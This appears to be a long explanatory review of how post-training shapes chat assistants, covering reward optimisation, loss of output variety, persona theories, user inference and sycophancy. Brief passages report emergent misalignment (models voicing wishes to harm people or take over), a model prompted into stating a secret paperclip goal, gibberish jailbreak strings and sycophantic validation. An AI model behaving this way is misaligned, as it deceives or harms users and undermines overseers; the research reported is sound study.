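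Maczan also compared the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. On average, the assistant without a template was 38% of the way from the base model to the assistant with one, and it lay between them in all eight pairs. The measure includes every difference between the conditions, so it can't show which behaviours account for the 38%. The study also didn't test base models with a template, so we don't know how much the template would have changed them.

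Morris later tried to restore plain text continuation in gpt-oss-20b. Prompts alone didn't work, VentureBeat (2025) reported, so he trained the model further on about 20,000 web documents. It then wrote ordinary text again, but a prompt with the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" could still make it respond like a polite chatbot.

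## How post-training narrows the answers to an open prompt

If ten people send "Hello" to a base model, they may get ten different kinds of document, whereas an assistant will probably greet all ten and offer to help. The chat template explains some of this sameness, since Yun and colleagues got more varied responses without it. Training also changes the model itself, and a short formula describes this change for training on rewards.

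### How rewards concentrate probability

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning make highly rewarded responses more likely. Taken to its limit, this would produce a model that always gives the one response with the highest reward. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so that training maximises

Σ_*y* π(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*,*y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

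Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is a possible response. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives the response, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model gave it. The reward *r*(*x*,*y*) is a score, often from a reward model. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from the model being trained. It measures how far that model has moved from the original, and β controls how strongly training penalizes this difference.

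*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result:

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that the values on the right must be divided by their sum to make the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so *r* − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the formula.

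Physicists know this expression as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had derived it by 2007. Research on language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Direct preference optimisation, the family of methods used to train Ministral 3 Instruct, builds on the same expression.

In this invented example, a base model can respond to "Hello" in three ways. It offers help with probability 0.10, gives a chatty reply with probability 0.30 and starts a monologue with probability 0.60. A reward model scores these responses 2, 0.5 and −1. The table shows the optimum for different values of β.

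| | Offer of help | Chatty reply | Monologue | Average reward | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | −0.25 | 1.30 |
| β = 2 | 26.6% | 37.7% | 35.6% | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| β = 1 | 50.8% | 34.0% | 15.2% | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| β = 0.5 | 85.9% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.99 | 0.06 |

The probability of an offer of help rises from 10% to about 51% with β = 1 and to about 86% with β = 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds between any two responses by exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β). An offer of help scores 3 points more than a monologue, so its odds relative to the monologue grow by a factor of about 20 when β is 1 and about 400 when β is 0.5.

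Weak optimisation for the reward makes this model's responses more varied, because it partly offsets the base model's strong tendency to write monologues. The responses narrow only when the optimisation is strong enough to make another kind of response dominant.

Rewards can also narrow the choice of wording. If "How can I help?" and "What can I do for you?" earn equal rewards, the formula leaves the odds between them unchanged. But a reward model may score one slightly higher, and with β = 0.05, a difference of 0.2 points multiplies the odds in its favor by about 55. A slight preference among raters could therefore make one phrasing the assistant's usual choice.

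### What the formula leaves out

The original model in the formula has usually already been through SFT, which uses no rewards and can narrow the responses on its own. SFT trains a model to match a set of examples, including how often each kind of response occurs in them. If 95 of every 100 example replies to a greeting offer help, a model that learns the examples perfectly will offer help 95% of the time, whatever the base model did. If four of the other replies are chatty and one is a monologue, applying the same rewards with β = 1 raises offers of help to 99%, compared with 51% when starting from the base model.

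The formula also describes a perfect optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every response the original model could give keeps some probability at this optimum, so the model can't collapse onto a single response. This guarantee is weak in practice. With β = 0.25, the monologue in the example has a probability of about one in 27,000.

A real network may be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case for rewards that only mark a response as valid or invalid. When β is small, any gain in the share of valid responses outweighs staying close to the original model. If the network can't spread its probability over all the valid responses and nothing else, repeating one valid response is an easy way to score well. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't include an estimate of how much a particular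 model's answers will narrow.

Developers sometimes drop the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pulls the model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pull. Without the penalty, a model that fully maximised the average reward would give only top-scoring responses, though training may stop long before that point.

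### Where OLMo 3 loses its variety

The formula can't show which stage of post-training removes the most variety from a real assistant's answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured this with OLMo 3, whose developers released the model after every stage. The study compared three lineages trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

The Think lineage writes out its reasoning before it answers. It was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The Instruct lineage answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from more sources. The RL-Zero lineage applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference tuning, in six versions with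 different rewards or lengths of training.

Karouzos and colleagues tested these 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, maths and questions about values. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. The main score was the average difference in meaning between responses to the same prompt, the kind of measure Yun and colleagues used for templates. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's score.

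| Lineage | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during SFT, whereas preference tuning accounted for a large share of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because two similar teachers would give similar answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since Instruct started from a model that had already lost most of its variety. But Instruct's SFT restored a median of 40% of what Think's had removed, so further post-training on broader data can bring back some variety.

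Post-training narrowed the meaning of the responses but not their wording. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Two of the assistant's stories could therefore have much the same plot but few sentences in common. The base model's low score for phrasing may come from base models' tendency to repeat themselves.

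Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses. About 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 57% to 64% remained on the maths tasks. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test, so most of the variety lost there was among programs that didn't work.

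The team placed an empty reasoning section at the start of each response to suppress the Think models' written reasoning. They report that variety didn't recover on any task, but their detailed scores show an exception for summaries.

| Tasks | Base model | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
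| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

Suppressing Think's reasoning restored most of the lost variety in its summaries of Reddit posts, but the summaries also got worse. A language model preferred them to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the recovered variety probably came from poor summaries. On the other 12 tasks, average variety didn't change, which supports the main conclusion that training had changed the answers themselves.

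This test concerns written reasoning, and the study never varied the chat templates. The test is therefore compatible with Yun and colleagues' results, and it can't show how much of OLMo 3's loss would disappear if the assistants received plain prompts.

RL-Zero is the clearest case of post-training that keeps variety, but it also changed the model less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The kind of reward made some difference to how much of the base model's variety remained. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, while the first coding version kept 88%.

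One coding version that trained for longer solved about two thirds of the HumanEval problems, far more than the base model. Its programs were about as varied overall as the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct programs were less varied (0.07 against 0.12).

### Predicting what people do

A model that gives fewer kinds of answer may be a poor stand-in for a population of people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, a collection of records from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every choice they made.

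In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it didn't. One person wrongly pressed R for "seaplane". A model that always predicts the right answer would fail to predict this. The test rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever the person did, including mistakes.

For each response, the researchers recorded −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people's choices better in almost every direct comparison.

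Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By convention even 0.2 is a small effect, so the result is convincing because of its consistency, not its size. The gap has also grown. For Qwen's instruction-tuned models it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

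Narrower output would raise the loss even if a model's most likely answer stayed the same. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that predicts those shares has an average loss of 0.97 bits, while one that gives A a probability of 95% has a loss of 1.77 bits. Both models favour A, so they would be equally accurate if each had to name one choice. Binz and colleagues measured accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models were also less accurate. Post-training had therefore changed which answer some models favoured, as it did in the "Hello" example, where the reward led the model to offer help instead of producing a monologue.

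The chat template can't explain the gap. The main comparison used no template, because all the models, including the post-trained ones, predicted people better without it. Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, also made little difference, with effects on predictions ranging from *d* = −0.02 to 0.02.

Post-training can also improve these predictions if its data come from people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of the same kind, predicted behaviour better on experiments it hadn't trained on, with an average *d* of 0.28. This gain is about twice the size of the losses from ordinary post-training.

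### Continuing the same text as a person

Psychology experiments mostly call for short choices. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied longer writing in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They started with 500 passages by human writers, divided equally among scientific abstracts, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept the first 75 to 100 tokens of each and compared three continuations of similar length: the writer's own, one from a base model and one from its post-trained version.

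They first measured how much of each continuation already existed in human writing. Their reference collection held roughly 600 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 2023. If ℓᵢ is the length in words of the longest passage that starts at word *i* and also appears in the collection, the score for a text of *N* words is

ρ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓᵢ.

| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
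|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The order is the same in every row, but the base model accounts for more than half of each drop. For college essays, post-training added only 0.83 to a fall of 5.03. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the collection includes the sources of some of the original passages.

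Detectors of AI-written text separated the two kinds of model much more sharply. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The detectors may have been trained mainly on assistants' output, which would make them likely to miss base-model text. Even so, a detector could hardly flag nearly every post-trained continuation in five kinds of writing unless the post-trained models shared some habits of style. The study didn't measure how much repeated responses to one prompt differ, so its results are evidence of a common style but only indirect evidence of narrowing.

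The models also received different prompts. Base models got the opening as plain text, usually after a short label such as "The following is a short story." Post-trained models got a chat request that named the topic and asked them to begin with the given words. To control for this, Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same plain text. Detection rates were still higher for the post-trained models, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt format explains part of the original difference, and perhaps most of it for Qwen.

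Readers would probably still prefer the post-trained versions. In a sample of 50 sets of continuations, a language model used as a judge favoured them over the base models' versions 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance. The relevance figure overstates their advantage, because the judge took into account instructions that the base models were not given.

### When a narrow answer is useful

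A person who types "Hello" to an assistant wants a sensible reply and has little use for variety. The base model's monologue would be a failure, however well written. Variety doesn't help with questions that have one right answer either, such as what year it is, because a wider spread of answers only means more wrong ones.

Even in maths, variety has some value because it can make up for unreliability. In the OLMo 3 study, the base model solved 56% of the school maths problems on one attempt, but 80% when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers. Its wrong answers were scattered, so the right one could still be the most common. The same method raised Think's score only from 93.0% to 93.4%, which reduced its lead over the base model from about 37 points to about 13.

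In comparisons judged by a language model, stories from the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's 97% of the time. But their 16 stories for each prompt had about as much variety as 2.6 completely different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. Someone who wants one story benefits from better quality and loses little from the reduced variety, but a teacher whose thirty students all ask for help with the same assignment may get thirty versions of a few plots.

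The loss matters most in surveys and simulations, where the spread of answers is the result. On prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. A researcher who asked it the same question a thousand times would mostly learn its most common answer, rather than how opinions differ. A base model is a better starting point for such work if the prompt sets up the right kind of document, though its wider spread of answers may still not match the population's.

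Researchers have also proposed changing the training objective so that users don't have to choose. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward for each outcome by the probability the model already gives it, which makes rare outcomes count for more. The ideal model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the monologue's reward is set to zero, the model in the "Hello" example would offer help 80% of the time and chat 20% of the time.

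*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) keeps a target like the one in the reward formula but changes how training measures the distance to it. The usual measure barely penalises a model for leaving out one of several good kinds of answer. Swapping the two distributions in the KL term would penalise the model for every good answer to which it gives too little probability, but that penalty is too hard to calculate over all possible responses. The method therefore compares probabilities within a group of responses newly sampled from the model. This should help preserve the kinds of answer the model still gives, but it can't directly bring back one that has stopped appearing in the samples.

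## What assistants assume about themselves and the user

Chat templates label two speakers, "user" and "assistant", but provide almost no other information about them. When a model answers "Hello" by offering help, it fills in part of both roles by writing as someone whose job is to help and treating the greeting as coming from a person who is present and probably wants something. "Assume" is shorthand here for patterns in a model's output or internal activations, and doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs as a person does.

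### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the fullest account of how post-training fills in the assistant's role. In their account, a base model has learned to simulate a huge range of characters, because predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the speaker. Post-training picks out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines its traits. They credit the idea to earlier writers and claim only to have named it and gathered the evidence.

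The account separates the language model from the Assistant, much as readers separate a novelist from a character. It also predicts what a model will learn from a training example. If the example pairs a prompt *x* with a response *y*, training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond to *x* with *y*. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule applied to kinds of character *c* instead of kinds of document:

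*p*(*c*|*x*,*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*|*x*,*c*) *p*(*c*).

Suppose a training example contains code with a hidden security flaw. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of character | Before the example | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | After the example | Chance of writing the flaw on request | After the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Careless | 8% | 30% | 53% | 80% | 8% |
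| Malicious | 2% | 60% | 27% | 90% | 2% |

Flawed code raises the probability of a malicious character from 2% to 27% when nobody asked for the flaw, but it is hardly evidence of malice if the user requested it.

Experiments have shown this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests later expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this broad effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for it to be insecure. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

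Training on descriptions of an assistant can also change the character a model adopts. One team trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Traces of human writers

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology". These words would be right in a base model's continuation, because the people who wrote about evolution in its training data were human. The assistant still used "our", although post-training had made the speaker an AI.

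Assistants sometimes speak as if they were human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie", and OpenAI's o3 has described making mistakes on its own MacBook Pro. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this response.

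"Our ancestors" is the weakest evidence of the four, because it is a set phrase that a model could copy from popular science writing without representing the speaker as human. The blazer is harder to explain as copying, since the model invented a detail that fits only someone with a body. But all four are anecdotes, with no figures for how often such slips occur.

Studies of the models' internals provide more systematic evidence. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into separate features, and the features found in a base model usually work on its post-trained version too. One feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Another team found an "Assistant axis", a direction in the activations that has the Assistant and helpful professionals near one end. The same axis exists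 in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

This evidence may be biased towards the theory. Features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later, so researchers would find them more often. Some features appear only after post-training, and they often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these new features made up less than 1% of the total.

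### Behaviour that fits less well

Some of what assistants write doesn't fit any plausible character. Models capable of advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Near-gibberish strings can make some models comply with harmful requests, although it's hard to imagine gibberish persuading a person.

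Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the limits of the language model, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a chemist who does. This is a reasonable explanation of each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it while odd behaviour is attributed to the model's limits. The theory is more convincing when it explains why changing the training prompts changes the result, such as whether the prompts request the insecure code.

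A model can also drop the assistant role when a prompt looks like part of another document. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a user message containing only `{prompt}`, it wrote the rest of a Python program. Programmers use this kind of placeholder to mark where a user's text will go, so code was a likely continuation. But the model was writing in the assistant turn, where the chat format should have made a reply much more likely.

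Conversely, the Assistant's traits also appear in text that someone else is supposed to be writing. Anthropic's researchers wrote a user message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

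The researchers repeated the test with 50 prompts. They paired each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it avoids, and used each pair twice, swapping which side of the coin led to which task. The post-trained model gave substantially more probability to the side that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. Because the post-trained model was made from this base model, the preference must have come from post-training, and it appeared before the assistant's turn had begun.

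This result rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which a post-trained model is still a pure predictor that has only learned more about one character. The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, the model itself may have acquired preferences, or it may have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. The Anthropic team doesn't think existing evidence settles which explanation is right.

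It also says that much more post-training could make the theory less useful. Networks have learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and the three researchers' impression is that the theory hasn't become less useful since, though they haven't measured this.

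### A role that began almost empty

Picking out a character is easy if the training data contains a suitable one. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that the data contained no suitable character for the assistant. A base model can predict what a well-drawn character would do because the preceding text reveals a lot about them. But developers specified the first assistants with little more than a few virtues, such as being helpful and harmless, and some sample conversations. The fourteen conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 show that the speaker is polite and accurate but reveal almost nothing else about them.

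The model had to fill gaps in the description of the assistant from its training data, including what people had written about AI and, after ChatGPT's release, about earlier chatbots. The result is partly circular, because describing the assistant as a program that predicts what the assistant would say does not help the model predict what it would say. On this view, most of an assistant's noticeable traits came either from early choices by developers, perhaps made with little thought, or from the model's attempts to complete the description.

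The essay is compatible with the persona selection model, which explains where the traits that developers left unspecified come from. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a commentary on the persona selection model, combines the two by claiming that the major laboratories, apart from Anthropic, made essentially no effort to give the Assistant a coherent personality and left the base model to determine it.

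In a comment on the essay, a reader called evhub agreed with nearly all of it but doubted that discussing possible future problems with AI alignment has a substantial effect. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. So such text can shape the assistant's character, though deliberately adding it is a stronger intervention than leaving ordinary discussion in the data.

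Another commenter thought the problem was probably smaller for Claude, because Anthropic had put more thought into its character and uses written principles in training. The current version of those principles, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long document that tries to deliberately define the assistant's character by describing the values and manner Anthropic wants the model to have. It also relies on an idea close to the persona selection model, that narrow training can change a model's broader sense of who it is. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues worry that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

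*Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) objects that people's characters are less fixed than they seem. Actors improvise, and many people change how they speak depending on who they are with. This narrows the difference between people and assistants but doesn't remove it. Someone who puts on a different voice to order a coffee still has a past that limits what they can truthfully say about themselves, whereas an assistant asked about its childhood has only the description it was given and the text it learned from.

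The role may not have become better defined over time. An April 2026 post by nostalgebraist describes assistant personas as "increasingly incoherent" in its title, though it labels the evidence as subjective observations.

### Guessing who the user is

Pre-training also rewards inferring a writer's traits, because those traits help predict the writer's next words. For example, someone who mentions a pension is more likely to mention grandchildren. An assistant can use the same inferences to decide how to address the user. The main studies of these inferences tested only post-trained models, so it is unknown how much post-training contributes to them.

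Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with no system prompt. After a short introduction, the simulated user made six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching films, and matched a stereotype in others, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

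The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the user's age, gender, race or socio-economic status from the model's activations, with "no information" as another option. At four points in each conversation, they inserted a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and applied the probes to the resulting activations. Separately, they asked the model direct questions such as "What is my race?" and made indirect requests, such as for a story about a festival from the user's culture.

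After an introduction with no personal details, the probes consistently predicted "no information". In neutral conversations, this prediction lasted to the end for OLMo and mostly did for Llama, and none of the models tended to assign the user to a group in its answers. However, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". The researchers had trained the probes only on introductions, so the drift could be an error the probes make on longer conversations.

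Stereotyped topics had a large effect on the probes' choices. By the end of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe chose "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But when asked for the festival story, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

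These effects were weaker when users stated their group, but they didn't disappear. When a user stated one gender and then discussed topics associated with another, probes on Llama still identified the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Adjusting the models' activations could push them back towards the stated group. Pushing them towards "no information" worked less well, and made some indirect answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

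### When a model has to guess

A second study seems to contradict the finding about neutral text. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 post-trained models 212 questions without names, pronouns or other explicit clues, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" They asked the models to infer the writer's gender, race, socio-economic status, location and education, with two possible values for each. The response rate for an attribute *A* is

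RR_*A* = *R*_*A* / *Q*,

where *R*_*A* is the number of questions for which the model named a value and *Q* is the total number of questions. Answers such as "unknown" counted as abstaining.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always guessed the writer's demographic traits, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Other models were selective; Qwen2.5-72B, for example, inferred education for over 95% of the questions but seldom guessed race or gender. Models that guessed mostly described the writer as white, urban, well off and highly educated, and usually as male. In the researchers' example, however, a model guessed that the writer of "What should I know before going on a cruise?" was female. Its stated reason was that women are more likely to plan leisure travel in advance.

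The two results are compatible, because Panda and colleagues asked for a guess. A model can have no strong evidence of who is writing and still name the most likely group when told to choose. Forced guesses also exaggerate small differences. If a model gives a 55% probability that the writer is a man and always names the more likely option, it will answer "male" every time, so its response rate will be the same as if it were nearly certain.

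"Neutral" also means different things in the two studies. The cruise question contains no personal details, but its topic is a clue about the user, since cruises cost money. Neplenbroek and colleagues chose bread and water to avoid such associations, and when they added some, the models they tested made inferences too. No model appears in both studies, so differences between models could also contribute to the different results.

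Panda and colleagues tested whether the guesses affect ordinary answers. Three models answered each question normally, then wrote one version for a man and another for a woman. The ordinary answers were slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance from the ordinary answer was 0.93 for the man's version and 0.96 for the woman's. But the topic may influence both the guess and the wording of the answer, so this doesn't prove that the model settles on a gender before it responds. Instructing the models to abstain when they lacked evidence removed most of the guesses, though some about education remained.

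A base model might well make the same guesses, since pre-training text already links topics to kinds of people. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 all have public base versions, so researchers could train the same sort of probe on the base and post-trained versions of each model and see whether post-training strengthens or weakens the inferences.

### Adult-like answers

Researchers can also study the default user by looking at whom the answers suit. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models that accept both speech and text 521 written questions, with no information about who was asking. A language model then judged whether each answer better suited a child or an adult. It judged more than half of every model's answers to better suit an adult, from 51.3% for Qwen3-Omni to 79.3% for Audio Flamingo 3.

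These figures measure the style of an answer more than the user's assumed age. In the study's sample answers on how muscles grow, the adult version discusses hypertrophy and protein synthesis, while the child's version compares the body's repairs to a tiny construction crew. Many adults would prefer an answer in between, which a judge with only two categories has to label as one or the other.

The default also depended on whether the question was written or spoken. In another part of the study, the prompt described both styles and asked the model to match the speaker. Given a written transcript, Qwen3-Omni used the adult style 73.5% of the time. When adult voices spoke the same questions, it used that style only 26.3% of the time, even though it could identify adult voices about three quarters of the time. The researchers suggest that training on speech favours a more conversational manner,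 which happens to resemble the style for children.

Models also have no consistent default for the speaker's gender. Ambilduke and colleagues told the models to choose between versions of an answer written for a man and for a woman, again from a transcript that didn't indicate the speaker's gender. On average, the models chose the woman's version for 77.9% of health questions and 58.5% of product recommendations, whereas most models in the study by Panda and colleagues favoured men. The advice itself may explain some of the health choices. For example, the woman's version of the advice on taking an iron supplement is to check, while the man's is that it usually isn't needed.

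### What the user seems to want

For many replies, what the user wants matters more than their age or gender. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) argues that wrong assumptions about what users want are a cause of social sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users instead of giving them an honest assessment. For example, a model that takes "Was I in the wrong?" as a request for comfort will probably offer comfort, even if the user wanted an honest answer.

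Researchers asked models to give the three descriptions of the user they considered most likely. For prompts about personal problems and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses on average. For ordinary conversations from WildChat, the common phrases mostly concerned creative writing. This suggests that the models infer a desire for reassurance from the subject of the prompt rather than expecting it from every user.

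The models also scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was right. The researchers then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. Each probe gives a direction **v** that corresponds to one assumption, and adding it to the activations **h** while the model writes makes the assumption stronger or weaker:

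**h**_steered = **h** + α**v**.

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support or validation generally made the answers more validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less so. Steering directly against sycophancy also reduced sycophancy, but it could lower a reward model's rating of the answers by more than half, compared with about a tenth for steering the assumptions.

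This is good evidence that something in these directions affects sycophancy, which a correlation alone could not show. But the labels may not capture everything the directions represent. Strengthening "seeking objectivity" was supposed to reduce sycophancy but instead made the answers more indirect. Steering also had little effect on factual sycophancy or on false beliefs about cancer, possibly because the models lacked the knowledge to correct them.

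To explain where the assumptions come from, Cheng and colleagues compared what people expect from an AI with what they expect from another person. For 48 statements written to hint at a wish for reassurance, 94% of responses about a person chose emotional support or encouragement, compared with 58% of responses about an AI. For 50 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' average score for "seeking validation" was above 0.72. The researchers conclude that models learned from conversations between people and have not adjusted to what users want from an AI.

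However, the two conditions used different questions. In one, participants judged what the writer was seeking, and in the other, they imagined asking an AI and reported what they would expect. A follow-up reduced this problem by asking what the writer wanted and changing only whether the message was addressed to an AI. People again expected users to want more information and practical help from an AI.

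Even so, the gap in expectations doesn't show that human conversation caused the models' assumptions. Preference tuning could have the same effect if raters liked reassuring answers, and the main experiments didn't include base models. The forum posts add to the doubt. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers were in the wrong, from a forum where strangers judge them, so human writing contains many blunt replies to this kind of question. A base model continuing such a thread might criticise the writer. If it did, and its post-trained version offered comfort, post-training would be the more likely cause.

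### The defaults developers write down

Developers also publish guidance on how a model should treat people it knows little about. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both describe intended behaviour, which a trained model may not show.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults" who can decide what is good for them. The phrase is mainly about respecting people's judgement, but it also implies that the user is an adult. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for people aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults. A bare "Hello" doesn't show whether these principles apply, so the system needs other evidence of age.

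OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to start by assuming good intent. The first version of the Model Spec, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among its default behaviours. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* describes a case from the constitution in which someone asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude should presume that the person wants to stay safe and give the information, but it should be more hesitant if the person asks for instructions for making the gas at home. The presumption of good intent therefore depends on how the request is worded.

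The setting is harder to assume, since a greeting might come from a member of the public in a chat window or from a programmer checking that a connection works. The first Model Spec asked models to support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use. The constitution covers Claude both in Anthropic's own products and through its developer interface. Where the Model Spec is ambiguous, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Spec's preamble should help resolve the question.

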